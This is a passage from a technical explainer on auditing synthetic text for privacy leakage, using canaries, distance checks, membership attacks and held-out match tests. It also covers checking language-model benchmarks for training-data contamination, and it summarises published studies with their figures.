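Canaries can supply some of that evidence. If an attack correctly flags 60% of inserted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of those left out, ε must be at least ln(0.60/0.01), or about 4.1, ignoring δ and sampling error. If the developer has proved a limit of 8, the true value lies between 4.1 and 8. If the developer claimed a limit of 3, there would be a mistake in the proof or the software.

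The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Suppose the clinic protects each note with ε = 1 and the harbour master has 12 notes. The limit for all her notes together is ε = 12, which lets the odds change by a factor of about 163,000. To protect patients, the clinic should treat each patient's whole file as one record. Even then, the guarantee does not cover what other patients' files reveal about her, such as a husband's notes that mention her dismissal. It also does not cover data used in earlier training if the clinic applied differential privacy only while fine-tuning.

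The same guarantee covers anything the clinic produces from the protected model, including synthetic notes, as long as the clinic does not use the real records again. If the clinic puts real notes in the prompt as examples, the model can copy from them, and the guarantee from training does not cover those copies.

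## Checking a privacy claim for synthetic text

Organisations that want to share synthetic text records often argue that the records are safe to release because none of them copies a real one. The same argument is common for synthetic tables, in which each row describes an invented person, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly for tables than for text.

### Distance checks on synthetic tables

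The best-known check is distance to closest record, or DCR. For every synthetic row, the tester finds the most similar row in the training data and measures how far apart the two are. The usual measure adds the number of categories that differ to the geometric distance between the numerical values. She then does the same for held-out rows, which are real rows that the generator never used. If d(A, B) is the list of distances from each row of A to its nearest row in B, the synthetic data passes when

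5th percentile of d(synthetic, training) ≥ 5th percentile of d(held-out, training)

The reasoning is that synthetic people should resemble the people in the training data no more closely than real people outside it do. A companion check compares the number of exact copies in the same way.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, reviewed the public claims of 12 companies that sell synthetic data. Eleven said their products complied with privacy regulations. Five of the 12 offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity checks or filters.

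DCR can understate or overstate privacy risk. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) objects that it averages over the whole dataset, although every individual needs protection. The rule above ignores how close the nearest 5% of rows are, so a release of 1,000 rows could contain 40 slightly altered copies of real patients' records and still pass, provided the other 960 were far enough from any real record. DCR can overstate the risk when many real people have similar records, because a synthetic row will fall close to one of them even if the generator never used that person's data.

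Membership attacks show how much leakage the check misses. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, using three generators on each of three public collections of personal data. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed DCR and two related checks. The researchers then trained 1,000 generators for each person they attacked, half with that person's row and half without it, and had a program learn how the outputs differed. For one combination, they attacked all 1,000 people in the training data. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, although every dataset had passed. In the combination with the most failures, 12% of the datasets failed, but excluding them did not meaningfully change the attack's success.

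The most exposed person was the only one in a US census sample whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Generators trained with that row produced someone from Holland in 92% of cases, and generators trained without it never did. Anyone who saw the value in a release could conclude that this person was in the training data. DCR missed this leak because the country was only one of 15 fields and hardly affected the distances. The synthetic people from Holland were not even the closest to the real one. An overlap score can likewise miss the harbour master, because "harbour master" counts for no more than any other two words.

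Unusual people are generally the most exposed. Yao and colleagues credit this finding to *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020), the first systematic study of membership attacks on synthetic tables.

The check can itself reveal private data if outsiders can run it. Someone who runs it twice, with and without a row describing one person, can learn from the difference whether that row matches a real one. A more elaborate attack by Ganev and De Cristofaro used access to a generator and to the similarity scores of its output. It recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data, using only synthetic datasets that had passed the check. Training the generator with differential privacy did not prevent the attack. Most of the leakage came from the scores, so the result does not apply to someone who sees only one published dataset, but it is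 a good reason not to offer users a live privacy score.

### What data-protection authorities ask

In Opinion 05/2014 on anonymisation techniques, the European Union's data-protection authorities ask whether someone can still single out an individual in a dataset, link records about the same individual, or infer information about an individual. Researchers still refer to the opinion, for example in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026). Other authorities have their own rules, such as Quebec's 2024 regulation on anonymization, so an organisation has to check the current requirements wherever it operates.

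Counting copied phrases does not answer any of the three questions. The harbour master's neighbours, for instance, could single her out from the paraphrased synthetic note and infer her condition. Ganev and De Cristofaro also found no established standard for using privacy measurements of synthetic data to decide whether it complies with the law. A company that calls its data "GDPR-compliant" because the data passed the company's own similarity test is therefore making a legal judgement that the test cannot support.

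Membership attacks are more relevant to these questions. Meeus and colleagues note that if nobody can tell from a release whether a person's record was used, nobody can reconstruct that record from it either. Membership in a clinic's data can itself be sensitive, because it reveals that someone was a patient.

### Leakage with almost no matching phrases

The main experiment in *The Canary's Echo* tests what an attacker can learn from synthetic text without access to the model that wrote it. Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on SST-2, a collection of about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews. They added about half of a set of 1,000 canaries to the training data, repeating each one 16 times. The first 30 words of each canary came from a real review, and the other 20 were a less predictable continuation written by the original model. The researchers then prompted the fine-tuned model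 for sentences with a positive or negative sentiment until they had as many synthetic excerpts as real ones.

The researchers counted how many of each canary's n-grams appeared anywhere in the synthetic text. The table gives the averages for text from four reference models, each trained on half of the canaries.

| n, in words | n-grams in a canary | Found when the model trained on it | Found when it did not |
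|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 | 49 | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 47 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 43 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A search for eight-word runs would therefore find almost nothing, whether or not the model had trained on the canary. Yet an attack that used only the synthetic text distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.76. It works as follows:

1. Count every word and every pair of consecutive words in the synthetic text.
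2. For each word in the canary, estimate its probability after the word before it:

P(w₂ | w₁) = (count of "w₁ w₂" + 1) / (count of w₁ + V)

where V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. Adding 1 prevents unseen pairs from having a probability of zero.

3. Multiply these probabilities to get a score for the whole canary.
4. Compute the same score from the synthetic text of each reference model, and divide the first score by the average of these.

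The score multiplies the probabilities of the word pairs, so small differences compound. If training on a canary makes each of its 49 word pairs 2% more probable, the score rises by a factor of 1.02⁴⁹, or about 2.6. A search for copied phrases would not detect this increase.

N-grams can reveal leakage that a conventional overlap check misses, because the conventional check looks for long runs and has no baseline for how many matches to expect if the model had not trained on the text. In a separate test on harder canaries, word pairs gave an AUC of 0.616, 3-grams 0.581 and 4-grams 0.530. Looking for the synthetic sentences most similar to each canary worked less well than using word pairs, with an AUC of 0.547 for Jaccard similarity and 0.530 for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

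Two of the canaries show why the comparison is necessary. The attack was most confident about one that contained the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice in a row. The target model's synthetic text also repeated the phrase, but no reference model's did. Even so, the longest run the canary shared with the target model's text was only 52 of its 296 characters. Another canary mentioned the film *The Sum of All Fears*. The target model had not trained on this canary but still produced a matching run of 30 characters, because the film's title is common in reviews. The attack correctly classified the canary as a non-member because its word pairs were less probable in the target model's text than in the reference models' text.

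The experiment favours the attacker, as a worst-case audit should. She knows the private data except for the canaries, as well as the training procedure, the prompts and the sampling settings. Each canary also appears 16 times, whereas most private records appear once. Even with these advantages, the attack identifies only 6.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If it flags a record that had a 50% chance of being a member, the chance rises to 87%. If it doesn't flag the record, the likelihood ratio is 0.931/0.99, or 0.94, so the chance falls only to 48%.

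Releasing only the text is much safer than releasing the model. With standard canaries repeated 12 times, an attack on the model had an AUC of 0.999, while the word-pair attack on its synthetic text had an AUC of 0.620. A canary had to be repeated 8 to 16 times as often for the text to expose it as much as the model did. Releasing more text also increases the risk, since the word-pair attack became more accurate when the researchers generated more text from the same model.

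An auditor can miss leakage by planting the wrong canaries. Very surprising canaries were the easiest to detect in the model but the hardest to detect in its output, because a model asked for a film review rarely writes anything like them. When the canaries were close to random text, the attack on synthetic text did little better than guessing. The main experiment therefore used canaries with ordinary openings.

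Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, replaced the word-pair counts with a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on the Enron emails with 3,000 canaries added, and generated 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails and measured how much more probable each canary had become. For canaries of the kind that Meeus and colleagues designed, repeated 10 times, this attack caught 17% at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the word-pair attack without reference models caught 1.8%. With three repetitions, the two attacks caught 2.1% and 1.6%, little better than chance.

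The attack model could also complete some canaries. Given a canary's first 50 tokens, it reproduced the next ten, exactly or with a few edits, more often if the canary was in the original model's training data. The attack model was trained only on emails the original model had generated, not on the canaries. The researchers still found that withholding the original model gave considerable protection, but they reject the assumption that synthetic data is safe merely because a model generated it.

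### Counting matches against a held-out half

Canaries measure the risk to planted records, but an organisation also needs to know whether its real records have leaked. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, use a method that requires no canaries, reference models or access to the generator:

1. Assign each person's records at random to a training half or a held-out half.
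2. Generate the synthetic data from the training half only.
3. List the rare features of both halves, such as a telephone number or a run of 11 to 20 words that occurs in only one record.
4. Count how many of these features appear in the synthetic data, separately for each half.
5. Test whether the training half has more matches than a random split would explain.

Matches with the held-out half are called phantom disclosures. The generator was never given that half, so these matches must have other causes. It may have learned a common area code and produced a real phone number by chance, or, if it is a language model, its earlier training data may have included the record from the internet. The tester doesn't need to know the cause of each match, because the same causes should produce about as many coincidental matches with the training half.

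Phantoms, or coincidental matches, can be common. The researchers found 763 matching identifiers, such as names and account numbers, in text from a model fine-tuned on fictitious financial documents. Of these, 492 were in the training half and 271 in the held-out half. Because the split was random, roughly 271 of the training matches are probably coincidental too. That leaves an excess of about 221, less than a third of the 763 matches.

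### Why 1,358 matches against 10 can prove nothing

The difficulty lies in step 5, because matches from the same record are not independent. The researchers therefore use a test that takes account of how the matches are distributed. Let m be the total number of matches, T the number in the training half, and dᵢ the number from record i. For features that occur in only one record, the test computes a lower bound on the training half's share:

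lower bound = T/m − √(½ × ln(1/α) × Σdᵢ²) / m

With α = 5%, the test reports leakage if the bound is above 0.5, the share expected by chance.

Suppose the synthetic data contains 20 matches, all from the training half. If they come from 20 different records, Σdᵢ² is 20 and the bound is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, which is clear evidence of leakage. If they all come from one record, Σdᵢ² is 400 and the bound falls below zero. The bound should be weaker in this case because one coin flip decided which half that record joined, so all 20 matches had a 50% chance of landing in the training half together.

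Overlapping runs of words make this problem severe. A single copied passage of 30 words contains 155 different runs of 11 to 20 words, so one record can contribute hundreds of matches. The table covers several kinds of synthetic data. For the "rewritten" data, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash each record and asked it to rewrite the record without repeating exact sentences or including personal identifiers, so any copying there comes from the prompt, not from training.

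| Synthetic data | Feature | Training matches | Held-out matches | Lower bound | Leakage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* comments, rewritten | Runs of words | 1,358 | 10 | 0.308 | No |
| Tweets, rewritten | Runs of words | 127 | 1 | 0.533 | Yes |
| Finance, rewritten | Runs of words | 26,602 | 1,676 | 0.792 | Yes |
| Job postings, rewritten | Runs of words | 4,492 | 3,753 | 0.456 | No |
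| Job postings, rewritten | Identifiers | 116 | 5 | 0.836 | Yes |
| Finance, fine-tuned | Identifiers | 492 | 271 | 0.590 | Yes |
| Finance, fine-tuned with differential privacy | Runs of words | 7,269 | 6,424 | 0.458 | No |

The result for the *New York Times* comments was not statistically significant, even though more than 99% of the matches were in the training half. Solving the formula for Σdᵢ² shows that the 1,368 matches provided only as much evidence as about three independent matches, which would all fall in the training half by chance one time in eight. The 128 matches from tweets provided as much evidence as about seven independent matches, which was enough for significance.

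A test on individual records did find leakage from the same comments. For each comment, the researchers used embeddings to measure how close the nearest synthetic comment was in meaning. Ranking the comments by this score gave an AUC of 0.93, while ranking them by the number of matching runs gave 0.73. One original comment complained about Colombian football clubs that drug traffickers had owned. Its nearest synthetic comment named the same traffickers and three clubs but used different sentences, so a search for shared runs could easily miss the match.

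The two AUCs probably describe different groups of comments. The embedding AUC of 0.93 covers only the 5% of comments that were least like the others. At most 1,358 of about 50,000 training comments had a matching run, so an AUC for runs over all the comments could not exceed about 0.51, and the reported 0.73 must come from a smaller group. Both methods detect real leakage, but the difference between 0.93 and 0.73 does not measure how much better embeddings are.

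Embeddings did worse than runs of words on the rewritten Finance documents, with an AUC of 0.53 against 0.65. This is probably because many loan forms and account statements mean nearly the same thing and differ only in details such as names and amounts. In the job postings, runs of words revealed no significant leakage, perhaps because employers reuse the same wording. Identifiers did reveal significant leakage, even though the prompt had told the model to leave them out. Testers should therefore search for wording, identifiers and meaning separately.

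A close match in meaning can also be misleading. The synthetic record nearest to that of a fictitious childcare worker called Richard Hunt had the same name and job, but a different date of birth and different parents. Someone has to read the closest pairs to see which private details, if any, the synthetic records reveal.

For the last row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned the model with differential privacy at ε = 10. An ordinary overlap check would find 13,693 copied runs, which would probably stop the release. But the matches were not independent. They carried only as much weight as about 280 independent ones, so the modest difference between the halves could easily be due to chance. If all the matches had been independent, the same difference would be about seven standard deviations from an equal split. The AUCs for individual records were 0.52 with runs of words and 0.50 with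 embeddings, and neither was significant.

Finding no matches does not prove that nothing leaked. On Panorama+, a set of fictitious personal profiles, the model trained with differential privacy produced no matching identifiers or runs of words, yet the canary attack from *The Canary's Echo* had a statistically significant AUC of 0.56. The canary attack missed leakage on the *New York Times* rewrites, where its AUC was only 0.51, so neither a search for matches nor the canary attack can replace the other.

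With equal halves and one match per record, the test also needs at least six matches before the bound can exceed 0.5. If a clinic's synthetic notes contain the telephone numbers of five patients, all from the training half, the test will not detect the leak. The clinic should still not publish the notes, so someone has to inspect every matching identifier regardless of the result.

### Deciding on a release

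Before generating any text, the organisation should hold out a random set of people, keeping all of each person's records on the same side of the split. It can use existing validation data if it chose that data at random, and the test has a version for unequal splits. If the organisation intends to fine-tune a model, it should also plant canaries in the training data and decide whether to use differential privacy.

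After generation, a sensible order is to start with the cheapest checks, since any of them may be enough to stop the release:

1. Search for long runs of words and personal identifiers that belong to only one person, and read every match.
2. Compare wording, identifiers and meaning with the training and held-out people. Count each person once as well as counting matches, so that one copied passage does not dominate the result.
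3. Attack the synthetic text using the canaries, with word pairs and reference models or with a language model trained on the text. *SynBench* (2025) directs a similar n-gram attack at outliers and compares the measured leakage with the theoretical limit for each ε.
4. If the organisation used differential privacy, confirm the value of ε and that it covers everything one person contributed.

Each result supports a different claim. The figures in the third and fourth rows are examples.

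| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The search finds no matches | "The release contains no run of 11 or more words found in only one patient's records." |
| The held-out comparison finds no significant excess | "These tests did not detect more matches with patients whose notes the generator used than with other patients." |
| The best attack catches 2% of canaries at a 1% false-positive rate | "The strongest attack tried caught 2% of planted records and wrongly flagged 1% of the others." |
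| Differential privacy holds with ε = 1 per patient | "Apart from a small stated allowance δ, the release cannot change the odds that a patient's records were used by more than a factor of 2.7." |

Only the last claim covers attacks that nobody has tried. The second claim should come with the number of people who had matches, so that readers can judge the test's statistical power. None of the four claims justifies calling the data "anonymous" without a separate assessment under the applicable law.

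If a check fails, the organisation should change how it produces the synthetic text, for example by removing identifiers from the source records or adding differential privacy, and then repeat all the checks with a new random split. Deleting the matching passages would leave any paraphrases and subtler traces in place. If the organisation instead generates new datasets until one passes, that dataset may have passed by chance.

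## Checking a benchmark for contamination

A benchmark score should show how well a model answers questions it has not seen. If the questions were in the training data, the score may be too high. Developers therefore search the data for benchmark items and delete any they find, a step they call decontamination. Nearly every filter they have described looks for matching strings, so it misses the same things as any other overlap check.

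### What developers filter and what they report

A typical filter lists the n-grams in each test item and deletes every training document that contains one of them, or a large enough share of them. The developer can then say that no remaining document shares a run of n words with the test. Readers often take this to mean that the model never saw the questions, which is a stronger claim.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares the filters in nine model reports, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every named method compares wording, using n-grams of sizes from 10 to 20. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning but does not explain how it works. Newer reports often omit filtering or refer readers to an older report.

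Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which it publishes with new models, differ in how much they disclose about contamination. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a separate section on decontamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, examines several benchmarks one by one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, discusses contamination only under individual benchmarks. One of these is ArXivMath, a set of problems from the abstracts of mathematics papers posted in June 2026. The model's training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic says it has not checked for overlap and cannot rule out some contamination.

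The April card shows how contamination can get past a filter. Anthropic had filtered out the images of CharXiv, a test of reading charts from scientific papers, but when it searched the training text for distinctive answers, it found most of the question-and-answer pairs. It also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on university exams and textbooks. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro out of the card because it had no good way to measure the effect on the score.

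Exact searches like this one find a lot of contamination. Xu and colleagues checked 24 benchmarks against public web data and found non-trivial contamination in 12 of them, with as much as 40% in SQuAD, a reading test. Most of the matching questions appeared with the correct answer.

Benchmark creators can make filtering easier by adding a unique string of characters, called a canary string, to their files. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces this practice to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tests whose creators asked developers to filter out any document containing the string. These strings mark text for removal, unlike the canaries in earlier sections, which are records that testers want the model to train on. A canary string does not help when someone copies a question to another website without it.

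A filter also has to cover every stage of training. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model with public training data, used a filter based on 13-grams. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that the data for the model's last training stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark, and of 70% or more of the puzzles with grids of four by four or larger. An ordinary overlap search of that data would have found these copies.

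Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that last stage. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the increase to training on the test puzzles. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the score had already risen by about ten points in the previous stage, where they found no copies of the puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

### Searching for reworded questions

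In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that string filters can miss contamination. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded and translated test questions. The usual filters did not catch the rewording, and the model's scores rivalled those of GPT-4, a far larger model.

One remedy is a soft string search. The version by Yoneda and colleagues represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words. By this measure, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" are about 62% similar. The number of similar phrases multiplies with each added word, so checking them all would take too long. Instead, the program builds phrases one word at a time and drops any partial phrase that does not occur in the corpus. A search usually takes less than 0.3 seconds.

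Yoneda and colleagues split each benchmark question into runs of ten tokens and flagged the question if at least 80% of the runs had a match in the corpus with a similarity of 0.6 or more. One flagged question asks about the difference between direct and alternating current and stops at "in dc, charges flow". The corpus contained nearly the same sentence, completed with the answer, "in one direction".

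A soft search still depends on wording, however, so it cannot recognise the same problem in a different story or programming language.

### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for semantic duplicates, training items with the same content or solution as a test item but different wording. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They used all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample from the main stage, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. The search had five steps:

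1. Compute an embedding for each passage of training text and each test item.
2. Rank the passages for each test item by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
3. From each of five training datasets, take either the 100 most similar passages or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1%.
4. Have a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each passage duplicates the test item.
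5. Have a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the pairs that the first judge flagged.

The researchers used the judges on two programming benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces contains 468 problems from programming competitions. The researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The closest passage was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that passage would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

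They labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the first judge's errors. The judge detected at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task, but when the training problem was more general than the test problem, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the judge misses some duplicates and the search covers only a limited number of passages. But false flags raise the figures. A test item counts as contaminated if the judges flag at least one of up to 500 passages. If they wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated passages, an item with 500 passages and no duplicates would have a 99% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The second judge must have removed some false flags, but the researchers give no error rate for the two judges together.

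This problem matters less for MBPP. The judge marked about 40% of the passages sampled from the most similar 0.1% as duplicates, far more than its errors could explain, so duplicates of these exercises are common. The figure of 75.9% for CodeForces is less certain because a problem typically had only a few duplicates. The judge did not flag any of the unrelated CodeForces pairs in the hand-labelled sample, but there were only 23 of them, too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

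The definition of a duplicate also makes a large difference. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but solved by the same algorithm. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A programmer who knows the standard solution to the second problem can adapt it to the first, but has to notice the connection. Other pairs are closer, such as an exercise on calculating the volume of a sphere and a function that does this in another programming language.

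### How many duplicates the filters catch

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed, including 1,150 pairs for CodeForces.

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character substrings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's word 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
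| MinHash similarity with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined figure for MBPP includes two tools made for comparing computer code, which removed only about 0.2% of the pairs each.

These rates are low partly because most of the pairs share an algorithm but not their wording, and no string filter could find those. But the filters also missed close copies. About 176 of the CodeForces pairs (15.3%) restated the problem almost word for word, and all the filters together removed only 125 pairs of any kind, so at least 51 close copies got past every filter.

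The rates might be higher on raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered its corpus and may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch.

The percentages are also rates per pair, not per test item. If a problem has three duplicates and a filter has an independent 6.5% chance of catching each one, the filter has an 18% chance of catching at least one. The rate per pair therefore understates the filter's chance of revealing that the problem is contaminated. But its chance of removing all three duplicates is only 0.065³, or about 0.03%, and the model can learn from any that remain.

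Suppose a benchmark has a 50% chance of being contaminated. If a filter catches 6.5% of contamination cases and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to 48%, using the likelihood ratio given earlier.

### Whether duplicates raise the score

Duplicates are a problem for a benchmark only if training on them raises the score. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries in which the model must pick the murderer from two suspects. They had found no duplicates of these stories in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so they could add duplicates themselves and compare models trained with and without them.

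They split the stories into two halves and generated four semantic duplicates of each story in the first half, 500 in total. Each duplicate was a new story that kept the original solution but changed some of the evidence. They then fine-tuned each of three models on three versions of a dataset with 10,000 examples. The first version contained no duplicates. The second replaced 500 ordinary examples with the semantic duplicates, and the third replaced 500 with four exact copies of each first-half story.

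The table shows accuracy after ten passes over the data. "Seen" stories are the first half, which had duplicates or copies in the contaminated data. "Unseen" stories had none.

| Model | Stories | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
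| Qwen3 8B | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the unseen stories by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 percentage points, and all three gains were statistically significant. The gain is least certain for Olmo 3, whose accuracy after five passes was about the same with and without duplicates. The later gap is partly due to a drop in accuracy from 57.4% to 51.0% in the model trained without duplicates. Measured against 57.4%, the gain is only five points.

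The researchers describe the dose as natural, but they took it from another benchmark, MBPP, because their search found no natural duplicates of the MuSR stories. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of passages were duplicates, which implies four duplicates per 10,000 passages (0.4 × 0.001) for each exercise. Beginners' programming exercises are among the most common problems on the internet, so the experiment shows what would happen if murder mysteries of this kind were as common as Python exercises. The researchers also devoted 5% of the fine-tuning data to one benchmark.

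The models improved on unseen stories, so practice with murder mysteries of the same format might have helped as much as duplicates of particular stories. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to train another model on new mysteries that duplicated nothing in the test.

In a second set of experiments, a chat version of Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on duplicates of half of a benchmark, with no ordinary data mixed in. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66% to between 85% and 88% on both the duplicated half and the other half, whether the training stories were exact copies or semantic duplicates. Some of this gain came from the quality of the answers, since an earlier test with answers from a weaker model reached only about 82%. Accuracy did not improve on True Detective, another set of mysteries, but Olmo 3 scored only 28% there, close to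 the 24% expected from guessing, so the test could easily have been too hard to show a real improvement.

The other two benchmarks gave different results. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies raised accuracy from 36.9% to 48.4% on the seen half and to 43.4% on the unseen half, but training on semantic duplicates hardly helped. When the researchers combined shuffled clues, new categories and reworded text, accuracy fell to about 28%. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

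Training on semantic duplicates raised MBPP accuracy from 46.4% to 55.1% on the seen half and to 53.6% on the unseen half. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain on the unseen half could be due to chance. Accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, rose more, from 55.3% to 67.0%. If that gain is real, the model got better at writing short programs in general, and this improvement explains part of its higher MBPP score.

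### Tests that need no training data

Outsiders usually cannot search a commercial model's training data, but they can look for signs of contamination in its behaviour.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) tests for contamination using the published order of a benchmark's questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any other. The tester computes the probability that the model gives to the questions in the published order and in many random orders. With 99 random orders, the published one has only a 1% chance of ranking first by chance.

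A positive result is strong evidence because the tester knows the false-positive rate. But the test requires token probabilities, and it misses any contamination that does not preserve the order of the questions, such as single questions copied to a forum, reworded questions, or a benchmark file that the developer shuffled before training. It also cannot show how much the contamination raised the score. The test does not apply if the questions are sorted by topic or difficulty, because a model might prefer that order without having seen it.

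**Parallel questions.** A tester can write new questions of the same type and difficulty as the benchmark's and compare the model's scores on the two sets. A model that has memorized the published answers should do worse on the new questions. Anthropic did this for 100 CharXiv questions by changing the question or the chart so that the correct answer changed. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Claude Mythos Preview's score.

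This is good evidence against a large effect from memorized answers. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because all three models may have scored higher due to easier new questions, which could hide a drop of a few points. At an accuracy of around 86%, a score on 100 questions also has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A comparison with parallel questions cannot detect an advantage that carries over to them. In the second MuSR experiment, training on duplicates raised accuracy equally on the seen and unseen halves, so comparing the two would have missed the gain.

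Some benchmarks use new questions. DeepSWE, which Anthropic used for Claude Fable 5.1, consists of 113 software tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. This prevents exact copies at first, but the tasks may still resemble older ones, and the protection fades if people copy the tasks online.

**Performance comparisons.** *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) compares a model's scores on two benchmarks with those of other models. If models that score 60% on a reference benchmark usually score about 65% on the benchmark under test, a model that scores 60% on the first and 78% on the second is 13 points above expectation. The tester then checks whether sampling error could explain the excess.

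This comparison can use reworded versions of the same questions to test whether the model depends on exact wording, new questions from the same source to test whether it knows particular items, or a different benchmark for the same skill to test whether its gains carry over. The method needs only scores, but it misses contamination that affects both benchmarks, or that affects the comparison models as much as the one under test. A high score can also have a cause other than contamination, such as a developer's decision to train more heavily on the tested skill.

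One way to check for contamination is to remove what a model needs to work out the answers and see how often it still gets them right. BrowseComp asks questions that normally require a long web search. When Anthropic gave them to Claude Mythos Preview without web access or time to reason, the model still answered 24.0% correctly. Some of its answers were long and showed real deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% accuracy among short answers a better upper limit on memorization. This method works only for tests that a model should fail without its tools.

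In the SWE-bench tests, models fix bugs in real software. Anthropic had Claude compare each proposed fix with the official one and estimate the chance that the model had memorized it. Removing the suspicious cases, 8% to 15% of each test, reduced Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. That supports Anthropic's conclusion that memorization does not explain the lead. But comparing fixes can miss memorization if the model remembers the official fix and writes it differently.

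### Is it wrong to learn from similar problems?

One reasonable objection is that training exists to let a model learn from similar problems. A model that has learned to find the largest sum in a list, and can apply the method to a string of 0s and 1s, has learned something useful. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this objection as valid. Developers may want to cover every common task in training instead of building models that can handle unfamiliar ones. The researchers reply that such developers should say so, because a test score normally assumes that the test and training data are separate. They add that a model trained to cover known tasks well may still be unable to solve new ones.

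How much contamination matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. A company that needs help with routine Python scripts can still learn something from an MBPP score, because its own tasks probably resemble many examples in the training data too. The same score is much weaker evidence that a model can reason about unfamiliar problems.

After training on exact copies of some MuSR stories, the Qwen models scored 99% to 100% on those stories and 66% to 75% on the others. Most of that gap must come from information about the particular stories, which is memorization as defined earlier.

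After the models were trained on semantic duplicates, their accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points on the seen stories and by 10 to 11 points on the unseen ones. Only the difference of three to six points could have come from knowledge of particular stories, and part of that may be chance. The rest of the gain is better described as the effect of training for this kind of test. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" when it extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

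A developer could be right that its model has not memorized a benchmark and still report a score that overstates the model's ability. An n-gram filter cannot determine whether the model memorized the benchmark or whether the score is inflated.

### A sequence of checks

A developer with access to the training data can work from cheap checks to expensive ones:

1. Search the data from every stage of training for exact and near-exact copies of the questions and answers, and read a sample of the matches.
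2. Plant reworded, translated and renumbered test questions in a copy of the data, and measure how many of each kind the search finds.
3. Search by embedding, have a language model judge the closest passages, and check the judge's errors on pairs labelled by hand. Report how many test items have duplicates as well as how many pairs the search found.
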